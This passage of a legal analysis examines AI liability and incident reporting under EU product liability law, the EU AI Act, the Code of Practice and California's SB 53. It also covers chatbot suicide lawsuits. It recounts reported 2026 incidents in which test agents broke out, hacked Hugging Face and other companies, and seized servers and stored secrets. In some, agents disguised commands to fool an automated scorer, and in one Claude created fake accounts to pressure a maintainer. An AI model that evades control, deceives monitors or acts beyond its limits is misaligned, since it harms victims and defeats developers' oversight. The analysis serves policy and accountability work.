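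| The agent was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | Show that a failing disk destroyed the photographs |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Show that the logs make proof manageable, or that another explanation is more probable |

The family might win on the third and fourth presumptions without any expert looking inside the model. A developer that kept no logs has none to disclose, but under the preamble, courts should also presume a defect if the product lacks legally required logging functions.

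The fifth presumption covers cases where even full disclosure does not help. The directive's preamble mentions machine learning as an example of complex technology. The claimant has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but does not have to prove this or explain how the AI system works. The claimant must still show that a defect or causal link is "likely", a word the directive does not define.

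How much the presumption helps a claimant depends on the country's standard of proof. According to the preamble, national courts often require a high degree of probability. If a court normally requires 90% certainty, a claimant whose evidence makes a defect 60% likely could win only with the presumption. In a country where anything above 50% is enough, the presumption may change very little.

A developer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time, but proving that it was unaware of the defect itself is not enough. According to the preamble, a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. After the incidents of July 2026, a developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have known that agents might break into other systems.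 Member states may exclude this defence for some kinds of product.

Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes earlier judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union that also eased the burden of proof on claimants. In 2015 the Court held that a pacemaker could count as defective because it belonged to a group with an unusually high failure rate, without proof that the particular device was faulty. In 2017 it allowed national courts to use presumptions in vaccine cases where scientists had reached no consensus. Every copy of an AI model version has the same weights, so under the pacemaker ruling one claimant's proof of a defect might help all the others.

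The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because only natural persons can recover losses under it. It covers the destruction or corruption of data but not leaks, and it excludes data used for professional purposes. OpenAI could also have pointed out that most of the attack came from a prototype it had never put on the market.

### Why the EU withdrew the AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, might have covered some of these losses. The Product Liability Directive deals with defective products, while this second proposal dealt with other civil claims for damage caused by AI, including claims based on fault. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the proposal would have created a rebuttable presumption of causality and let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems.

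In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposed AI liability directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The announcement followed a Paris summit where U.S. Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation. American opposition may have influenced the decision, but the proposal's prospects were already poor, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). In May the European Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. Some lawmakers and member states tried to save it, as Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*, but the withdrawal became official in October.

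Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, argued that the directive would have led to different rules in different member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). This is a weak reason for having no common rule, since national rules on fault already differ. A study for the Parliament had also raised concerns about fragmentation but recommended replacing the proposal with a regulation on software liability, which would apply directly in every member state. Without the directive or such a regulation, a company in Hugging Face's position has to rely on national law.

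### Chatbots, suicide and violence

People who sue over a chatbot in the United States cannot rely on a table of listed injuries. They generally have to prove, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the product was defective or the company was negligent, and that the defect or negligence caused the harm.

Most of the leading cases are against OpenAI. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had harmed users' mental health and driven some to suicide (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). In August another judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Four more people sued on 14 October, and the organisation behind their suits expects their cases to join the coordinated proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix,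 *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

One of the coordinated cases concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide. The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT coached him. OpenAI replied that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It said he had told the chatbot that he had suicidal thoughts years before he started using it, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

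His earlier suicidal thoughts are evidence of another cause, but they do not rule out a contribution from the chatbot, since someone already at risk might have survived without it. The defendant could cite the 100 referrals as evidence that a safeguard was working, but the plaintiffs could answer that the software had detected signs of danger more than 100 times and the conversations had continued. Experts could replay the conversations to find out how often the model gives harmful answers, but they could not test whether the boy would have made the same decision without the chatbot. Causation will therefore remain a matter of judgement even with complete logs.

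Courts may also have to decide causation separately for each harm. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. A state case concerns her death, and a federal case concerns his. In April 2026 the federal judge refused to pause the federal case, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He reasoned that deciding whether the chatbot's design caused the killing would not necessarily settle whether it caused the suicide, as The Answer San Diego reported in *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

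When a user attacks other people, a company can also argue that it could not have foreseen the crime. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In September 2026, it filed dozens of similar requests in suits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

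A dead user's family may find the conversations on a phone, but the victims of such attacks have no access to this evidence. British Columbia's attorney general, who also sued OpenAI in September, said the company had refused to share the attacker's chat history, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). OpenAI has also lost a bid to keep the logs secret, according to Global News's *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

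Before they reach causation, the parties may dispute whether a chatbot's answers are a product. Defendants often call the answers speech, while plaintiffs target the system's design, according to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026). The law firm describes *Garcia v. Character Technologies* as an early test of the plaintiffs' approach. Character Technologies agreed to settle in January 2026, according to AI Productivity's *California Court Consolidates 12+ ChatGPT Harm and Suicide Lawsuits Against OpenAI*. The same dispute could arise in Europe, because the new directive covers software but not information.

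State governments may avoid some of these difficulties. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly over allegedly unfounded claims that its products were safe. They probably have less need to prove what caused any one death, because the main question is whether OpenAI misled the public. Bernard and Hendrix report that the complaints cite the Hugging Face attack, and that Iowa's has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

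### Paying for harm that a product did not cause

The main objection to presumptions is that they make companies pay for harm they did not cause. For example, a product might have injured 60 of the 100 people who meet a presumption's conditions. If only 10 of the 60 could prove causation without the presumption, the other 50 would receive nothing. With the presumption, all 60 would be compensated, but so would the 40 whom the product did not injure, unless the company rebutted their claims. If it could disprove 30 of those 40 claims, it would wrongly pay only 10.

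The size of the error therefore depends on how common the injury is without the product. Anaphylaxis within four hours of a vaccination is unlikely to be a coincidence. By contrast, if 100 million people used a chatbot every day and 10 in 100,000 of them died by suicide each year for unrelated reasons, 10,000 people a year would die by suicide soon after a conversation with it. A table that presumed causation from timing alone would be a poor rule for such suicides.

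Even the vaccine table is open to dispute. The U.S. health department proposed removing shoulder injuries from it (HHS, 2019), but they were still listed in August 2026. An error in the table also affects vaccine makers less directly, because claims are made against the government, whereas the manufacturer pays under the EU directive.

The usual reply, that only the company holds the evidence, goes further than the directive's preamble, which states that claimants are often at a significant disadvantage in getting and understanding information about a product. Claimants have that disadvantage with an agent's logs, but less so with a user's medical history, which the family is more likely to have. The directive accordingly lets defendants request evidence from claimants. In *Althen*, neither side held the missing evidence, because scientists had not yet produced it. The court relied instead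 on Congress's decision to favour injured people in close cases.

The reply is most convincing when the presumption applies because a developer refuses to hand over its logs, since the developer could have avoided the presumption by producing them. It is weaker when the developer has disclosed everything and the cause is still unclear. Both sides then have the same records, and the legislature has to decide which side should lose if the cause remains uncertain.

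## Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI according to its risk, requires companies to report certain harms to the authorities before anyone has proved the cause. Article 73 sets this duty for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a power grid. Article 55 sets a separate duty for the most capable general-purpose models, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

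### The four harms

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four harms. The EU did not change this definition when it amended the Act in July 2026 (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Companies have complained that many of the definition's terms are vague, according to DLA Piper (2025). The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is meant to explain these terms for high-risk systems.

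| Harm in Article 3(49) | How the Commission's draft reads it |
|---|---|
| (a) A death, or serious harm to a person's health | Includes life-threatening illness, a stay in hospital, even temporary loss of a bodily function, and psychological illness that stops someone functioning day to day |
| (b) A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Irreversible if, for example, it destroys records that nobody can restore or equipment that takes years to replace |
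| (c) An infringement of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights | Only significant interference on a large scale, such as recruitment software that excludes people by ethnicity |
| (d) Serious harm to property or the environment | Property must become unusable for its purpose, with damage above 5% of its purchase price; environmental harm includes contamination and disruption of ecosystems |

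The word "irreversible" in (b) excludes many serious disruptions. If faulty grid software cuts off power to two million people for six hours and engineers then restore it, the blackout does not meet (b). It would meet (a) if someone died because a home ventilator lost power.

The Commission's reading of (c) is open to challenge. The Act requires harm to health, property or the environment to be "serious", but it does not require this of infringements of rights. The Commission adds that requirement, arguing that Article 73 covers only serious incidents and that too many reports would overwhelm the authorities. The first reason is circular, because Article 3(49) defines what counts as a serious incident. A company that does not report a minor infringement is therefore relying on a reading that a court could reject.

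Each of the four harms counts only if it has happened, so a near miss is never a serious incident. The visa applications that Anthropic's agents filed would probably not have qualified even if Article 73 had covered those agents.

### Reporting under Article 73

The provider, the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name, reports a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it occurred. An organisation that uses the system, such as a bank or an employer, must tell the provider immediately if it identifies a serious incident. In the Commission's draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the organisation takes over the provider's duties.

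Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link. The Article also sets final deadlines, which run from the day the provider (or, where applicable, the user) becomes aware of the incident.

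| Serious incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A provider that finds a probable link between its AI system and the harm on day 3 must report on day 3. If it still does not know the cause on day 15, it apparently has to report anyway, because the limit applies "in any event". The provider could object that an event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm, so it was not "aware" of one until it knew of the link. An authority should be able to defeat that argument, because it would make the 15-day limit almost redundant: a provider must already report as soon as it finds a probable link.

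The provider may submit an incomplete first report. It must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's draft gives software updates, overwritten training data and modified log files as examples. If Article 73 had covered OpenAI's test environment, the company would have had to consider this rule before rebuilding the server its agents had taken over.

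The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures, and it must pass every serious incident on to the Commission.

### A doctor who relies on a wrong result

The Commission's draft says that an indirect link is enough, and its first example is an AI system that misreads a medical image and leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. Suppose hospital software examines a chest scan and finds no sign of cancer. The radiologist accepts the result and sends the patient home. Nine months later the patient comes back with a tumour that has spread. The draft leads to four questions:

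1. Did the system malfunction? Yes, because a misclassification counts.
2. Was the harm serious? Yes, because the illness threatens the patient's life.
3. Would the harm have happened in the same form without the error? If the radiologist would otherwise have seen the tumour, the error is a cause, even though a person took the final decision. If nobody could have seen the tumour on that scan, it is not.
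4. Did the hospital use the software as intended, or misuse it in a way the provider should have foreseen? If a technician had run it on the wrong kind of scan and nobody could have expected that, the draft would exclude the case.

The third question is harder when the answer is a probability. If radiologists working alone find such tumours 40% of the time, there is a "reasonable likelihood" of a link in ordinary English. But the draft's explanation of causation confusingly puts "reasonably likely" next to "more probable", and a provider could take this to mean that anything under 50% is not reportable. That would apply the standard of a civil trial to a reporting duty. The Commission should remove "more probable", since a regulator learns most from such doubtful cases when it can compare many of them.

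The choice of example is also a problem, because software that diagnoses disease from scans is normally a medical device. Article 73 requires reports about medical devices only when fundamental rights are infringed, so the provider would report the missed tumour under the EU's medical device rules instead. Article 73 might apply if the software missed far more tumours in one ethnic group than in others.

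A similar limit applies to some providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, such as those on cybersecurity or critical infrastructure. In the draft's example, an AI system used to ration electricity systematically cuts off low-income areas. The provider would report the discrimination under Article 73 and the power cuts under the other laws.

The principle is more useful outside medicine. If an AI system leaked a password and a criminal used it a week later to wipe a company's machines, the criminal's decision would not by itself break the causal link between the leak and the damage, just as the radiologist's decision did not break the link in the earlier example.

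### Whether Article 73 applies yet

The Act required the Commission to issue its guidance by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft on 26 September, with comments open until 7 November. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. No final version appears to have been published. The Commission's consultation page still offers the draft, in which several lists end in dots where more examples should go.

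The start date of Article 73 is also not entirely clear. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a separate law from the proposal on data breach notices, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the new schedule concerns sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, so on paper it has applied since 2 August 2026.

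Section 1 of Chapter III determines which systems are high-risk. Until it applies, a provider can argue that it has no high-risk system and therefore nothing to report. An authority could reply that the EU would have postponed Article 73 too if it had wanted to delay reporting. The provider's argument is probably stronger, so Article 73 may produce few reports before December 2027.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

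The duty for general-purpose models is already in force. Article 55(1)(c), as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires a provider of a model with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The provider reports to the AI Office, part of the Commission. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has the capabilities that put it in this class, but the provider may try to rebut this.

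The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, sets reporting deadlines in days, which Article 55 does not. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Companies that follow the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance. Those that do not follow it bear a burden of production, because they must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

| Serious incident | First report due after the company learns of its model's involvement |
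|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

As in Article 73, a reasonable likelihood that the model caused the incident is enough to require a report. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. It must then send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. For example, a company that learns on 1 March that its agent has broken into a bank's computer systems must report by 6 March and send an update by 3 April. If it resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June.

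The five-day category matters most for AI agents because it covers cybersecurity breaches, which are not among the four harms in Article 3(49). The Code does not require companies to report near misses. However, Hennis (2026) notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that signatories must consider near misses when they identify systemic risks, and that a near miss can oblige them to reassess their safety framework. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

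### What OpenAI told the Commission

On 31 July 2026 a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their incidents before the public knew, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and announced it the next day. By the official's account, then, OpenAI told the Commission within about a day, well within the Code's five-day limit. Anthropic had identified its three incidents by 24 July, so its limit ended on 29 July, and it published them on 30 July. The official gave no dates, so it is unclear whether Anthropic told the Commission in time.

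It is also unclear whether either company filed a formal report at that stage. The Commission later confirmed a filing about the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had used as a message board, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems.

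It is doubtful whether OpenAI was required to file the report on the wiki. Hennis could not fit the episode into any of the four harms, since nobody was hurt and agents filling a dormant website with posts falls far short of serious property damage. He suggests that the Code's assurance about admissions makes it easier to report such doubtful cases. If the report was required, whether it was late depends on the filing date, which the Commission has not disclosed.

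The Hugging Face attack is a stronger case, but it also fits Article 3(49) badly. No one died, and no critical infrastructure suffered irreversible damage. The agents copied code and credentials, which left Hugging Face's property usable. Stolen personal data might indicate an infringement of data protection duties, but the Commission's draft for high-risk systems would require large-scale interference. Under the Code, however, the attack is plainly a serious cybersecurity breach.

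This difference could matter in court because the five-day limit is a voluntary commitment, and the Commission can fine a signatory only for breaking the Act. To defend a fine for ignoring the limit, the Commission would have to persuade the court that the Code's category is a fair reading of "serious incident", or that the attack caused one of the four harms.

The Code might also have required an earlier report. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI and gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure. If OpenAI had recognised the server takeover it found on 5 July as a serious breach by its own models, the five-day reporting deadline would have passed just before the attack on Hugging Face.

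### The exemption for research and testing

All this assumes that the Act covers what happened in the tests, but Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, explains that the definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

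Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the reporting duty because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. He considers the gap structural, since developers run their most demanding tests before release, and notes that air accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified operations.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, take the opposite view, that this attack is reportable, but warn that future incidents may not be. The simplest argument for this view is that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, accounted for about 5% of the agents. Testing a model already on sale is not testing "prior to" its release, and Article 55 does not require the model to have done most of the damage. The argument depends on whether Sol was on the EU market by 11 July, and it would not cover an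 attack involving only prototypes.

A second argument is that the prototype could count as part of a model OpenAI had already placed on the market. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run (the first and longest stage of training) as a single model. The Commission could therefore make this argument if the prototype came from the same run as a model on sale. OpenAI would know whether it did, so the Commission could ask the company.

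Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act's scope. The Act's preamble gives this some support, since it treats certain internal uses as equivalent to release, such as those essential to a service for customers. The argument would be stronger for an agent that writes a company's software than for a prototype in a hacking test.

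Article 2(8) has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation, meant to gather data on how a system performs its intended task. OpenAI's test fits this definition poorly because OpenAI meant to keep its agents offline, even though they reached the real world. Anthropic's tests fit slightly better because the internet connection was open from the start, but Anthropic believed it was running a simulation.

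The Commission may find it easier to enforce a different duty in Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The word "development" would mean little if every event before release were exempt. OpenAI can answer that Article 2(8) limits the whole Act, including Article 55, and that the duty covers only the later development of models already on the market. Both readings are defensible, and no court has ruled on them.

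### What the Commission can demand and what it must prove

The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. They require different amounts of evidence.

| Power | What the Commission needs |
|---|---|
| Demand documents and information (Article 91) | A legal basis and a stated purpose |
| Evaluate the model itself, if necessary with access to its source code (Article 92) | Insufficient information from the provider, or a need to investigate systemic risk |
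| Require measures to reduce the risk (Article 93) | An evaluation that raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | A finding that this is necessary and appropriate |
| Impose a fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent infringement, or a failure to cooperate with one of the demands above |

The order mostly makes sense, because a demand for documents costs a company much less than a recall. But the Act, oddly, sets a specific evidential test for risk-reduction measures and only a general one for a recall. A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a recall, since EU measures must be proportionate.

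To fine a provider for an infringement, the Commission must show that a duty applied and that the provider broke it intentionally or negligently. It must give the provider a hearing first, and the Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. The Commission does not have to prove that anyone suffered a loss, or that the model caused one, unless the duty depends on it. A case about inadequate risk assessment would therefore need much less evidence of harm than a claim for damages. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

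In the Hugging Face case, negligence may be the easiest of these elements to prove because OpenAI missed warning signs. Proving that a duty applied at all is much harder. OpenAI could also object that the attack took place in July, before the Commission could impose fines. The Commission would then have to rely on failures that continued into August, such as an uncorrected risk assessment.

The Commission could more easily fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer to a request for information. It would only have to compare the answer with the company's records, and would not need to settle what happened in the test or whether the model was on the market. The requests therefore have some force even while the scope of the Act is in dispute.

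The Commission confirmed its first requests at the end of August, and Huxiu puts the number of recipients at more than 30. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about their incidents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and demanded more. It asked, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises further questions on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

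Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc reports that a spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies". Opening an investigation would not establish an infringement.

An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also describes, objects that the Act's most demanding duties rely on what companies declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The Commission's power to evaluate models partly provides this, since it could rerun the July scenario itself. But Article 73 bans altering a system before telling the authorities only for high-risk systems. Article 55 contains no such ban, so the Commission would depend on OpenAI having kept the prototype and the test environment.

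## Critical safety incidents under United States law

The 2026 incidents began in tests of unreleased models, which the EU's AI Act may not cover. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) does cover such tests. Since January 2026 it has applied to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, released or not, and it has no exemption for research. But most of its reporting duties begin only after someone has died or been injured.

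### Four kinds of critical safety incident

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds:

- **Weight theft:** someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
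- **Catastrophic harm:** harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

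A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
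- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

These thresholds are high. If agents attacked 400 companies at once and did $2 million of damage to each, the $800 million total would still be below the damage threshold. A fall in the companies' share prices would not count, because the statute excludes lost equity value.

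Only the deception category can apply when nobody has suffered any harm, so it is the only one that covers near misses.

### Deadlines and the contents of a report

The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. It may amend its first report later.

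The 24-hour rule can miss dangers that have not yet caused harm, because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four categories of incident require harm. For example, a developer might find one of its agents inside a hospital's network, where the agent could switch off ventilators. If no patient has been harmed yet, the developer may not have to report this unless the agent also deceived the developer.

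Under the act's final wording, a weapon that has not yet hurt anyone does not clearly qualify, but the legislature probably did not intend this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, gives the example of a developer that must notify law enforcement immediately after detecting that its model helped to develop a bioweapon. A court might still follow the committee's example, because the act requires courts to interpret it liberally.

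A report under SB 53 must include the date, a short description, whether the incident involved internal use of the model, and "the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident". A developer that reports deception therefore has to explain why its own model demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A medical device maker can report an injury to the FDA while denying that its product was the cause, but SB 53 has no clause saying that a report is not an admission. The reports are exempt from public records requests, which protects the company's reputation but does not protect it in court. A form that asked only for the facts and left the classification to the Office of Emergency Services would probably produce more reports of doubtful cases.

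Members of the public can also report incidents, though the office does not have to review their reports. Hugging Face could have used this route in July 2026, but it would have had to explain why the attack qualified without knowing whose model had carried it out.

A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no penalty under the act.

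In such a suit, the Attorney General would normally have to prove that the event met the definition. A developer that did not report the event therefore benefits if this is in doubt, whereas under the GDPR such doubt is a reason to report.

### What the legislature removed

SB 53 is the successor to SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both. An earlier analysis by the same Assembly committee, from July 2025, shows that SB 53 originally defined a critical safety incident much more broadly.

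| Category | July 2025 draft | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | Reportable even if nobody suffers harm | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic harm | Based on a risk to more than 100 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage | Based on a risk to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property | Death or bodily injury only |
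| Deception | Reportable if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it | Also has to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

The September analysis lists these changes among several that the bill's supporters accepted "to address opposition concerns". It describes some categories as now covering incidents that "actually result in harm". Other amendments dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to technology industry lobbying.

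The lower casualty figure made the law slightly broader, but another change to the same definition narrowed it. The July draft counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", while the final law counts only harm from a single incident. If agents made 50 separate attacks over a summer and each did $30 million of damage, the total would be $1.5 billion, but each attack would fall far below the threshold.

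The change to the rule on weight theft is the hardest to defend. A developer cannot retrieve copied weights, and a thief may not use them for months. If criminals copied a model's weights in March and used them in November to poison a town's water, the developer would have no duty to report the theft until November, when a warning could no longer help the town.

The act's whistleblower provisions have their own definition of a critical safety incident, which still includes theft of model weights if it causes property damage. The drafters seem to have overlooked this definition. The difference probably has little effect, because the provisions use the definition mainly to identify which employees the act protects.

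### The Hugging Face attack under SB 53

The attack on Hugging Face does not fit the categories for weight theft or loss of control. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, which copied private code and credentials, but nobody has reported any death or injury.

Catastrophic harm is a closer question. The agents' conduct matches the definition of a catastrophic risk, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, but no known estimate of the damage comes near $1 billion. OpenAI could argue that a catastrophic risk materialises only when the casualties or the damage pass the threshold. The state could answer that the threshold describes the *risk*, whereas the reporting category refers only to "harm". On that reading, a developer that runs a dangerous group of agents has created a catastrophic risk and must report any harm they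 do. OpenAI's reading is more natural, because a risk of 50 deaths has not materialised if nobody died.

The best argument for a duty to report is that some agents engaged in deception by disguising their commands to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI could object that a scorer is a grading tool and not part of its "controls or monitoring". But the disguise would also have misled anyone who monitored the agents through their transcripts. The exemption for evaluations should not apply, since OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI.

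The state would have most trouble showing that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The act does not specify how to measure such an increase or what to compare it with. METR found only small trials of the disguise, so the state would have to rely on the attack as a whole. OpenAI could reply that the disguised commands contributed little to the attack.

State officials considered the attack below SB 53's threshold and concluded that no report was due, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, considers it unclear whether any of the past year's incidents had to be reported, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). The state is probably right about the three categories that require harm, but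 it is unclear whether the attack qualified under the deception category. If the attack did qualify and OpenAI discovered this on 20 July, when it connected its agents to the break-in, the report was due by 4 August.

Most of the other incidents are easier to exclude. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Claude created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer, but the act covers only deception of the developer. The visa applications and the break-ins at three companies caused no known injury, and nothing published suggests that Claude used deception to defeat Anthropic's monitoring.

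SB 1047 would have been more likely to cover the attack on Hugging Face because, according to the September analysis, its penalties extended to models that caused property damage or theft. Pho reports that Wiener considers the choice of a narrower law a mistake. OpenAI opposed SB 53 before its agents attacked Hugging Face but has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

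The result also undermines the main argument for SB 53, which is that the law will produce evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may be the wrong ones and late rules may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma, so the paper recommends that California make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A definition that excludes the most serious known attack by AI agents provides very little of that information.

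The act requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This required review does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident".

### Duties that do not depend on an incident

The Attorney General can also enforce other duties under SB 53. A large frontier developer must publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

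The state could penalise a breach of the framework by comparing what a developer promised with what it did, without proving any injury. A developer can make a breach harder to prove by promising little. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law sets no minimum standard for a framework, and that a company can drop a commitment by publishing a new version. The group expects that, without outside checks, the state will enforce the law only in "fairly egregious cases".

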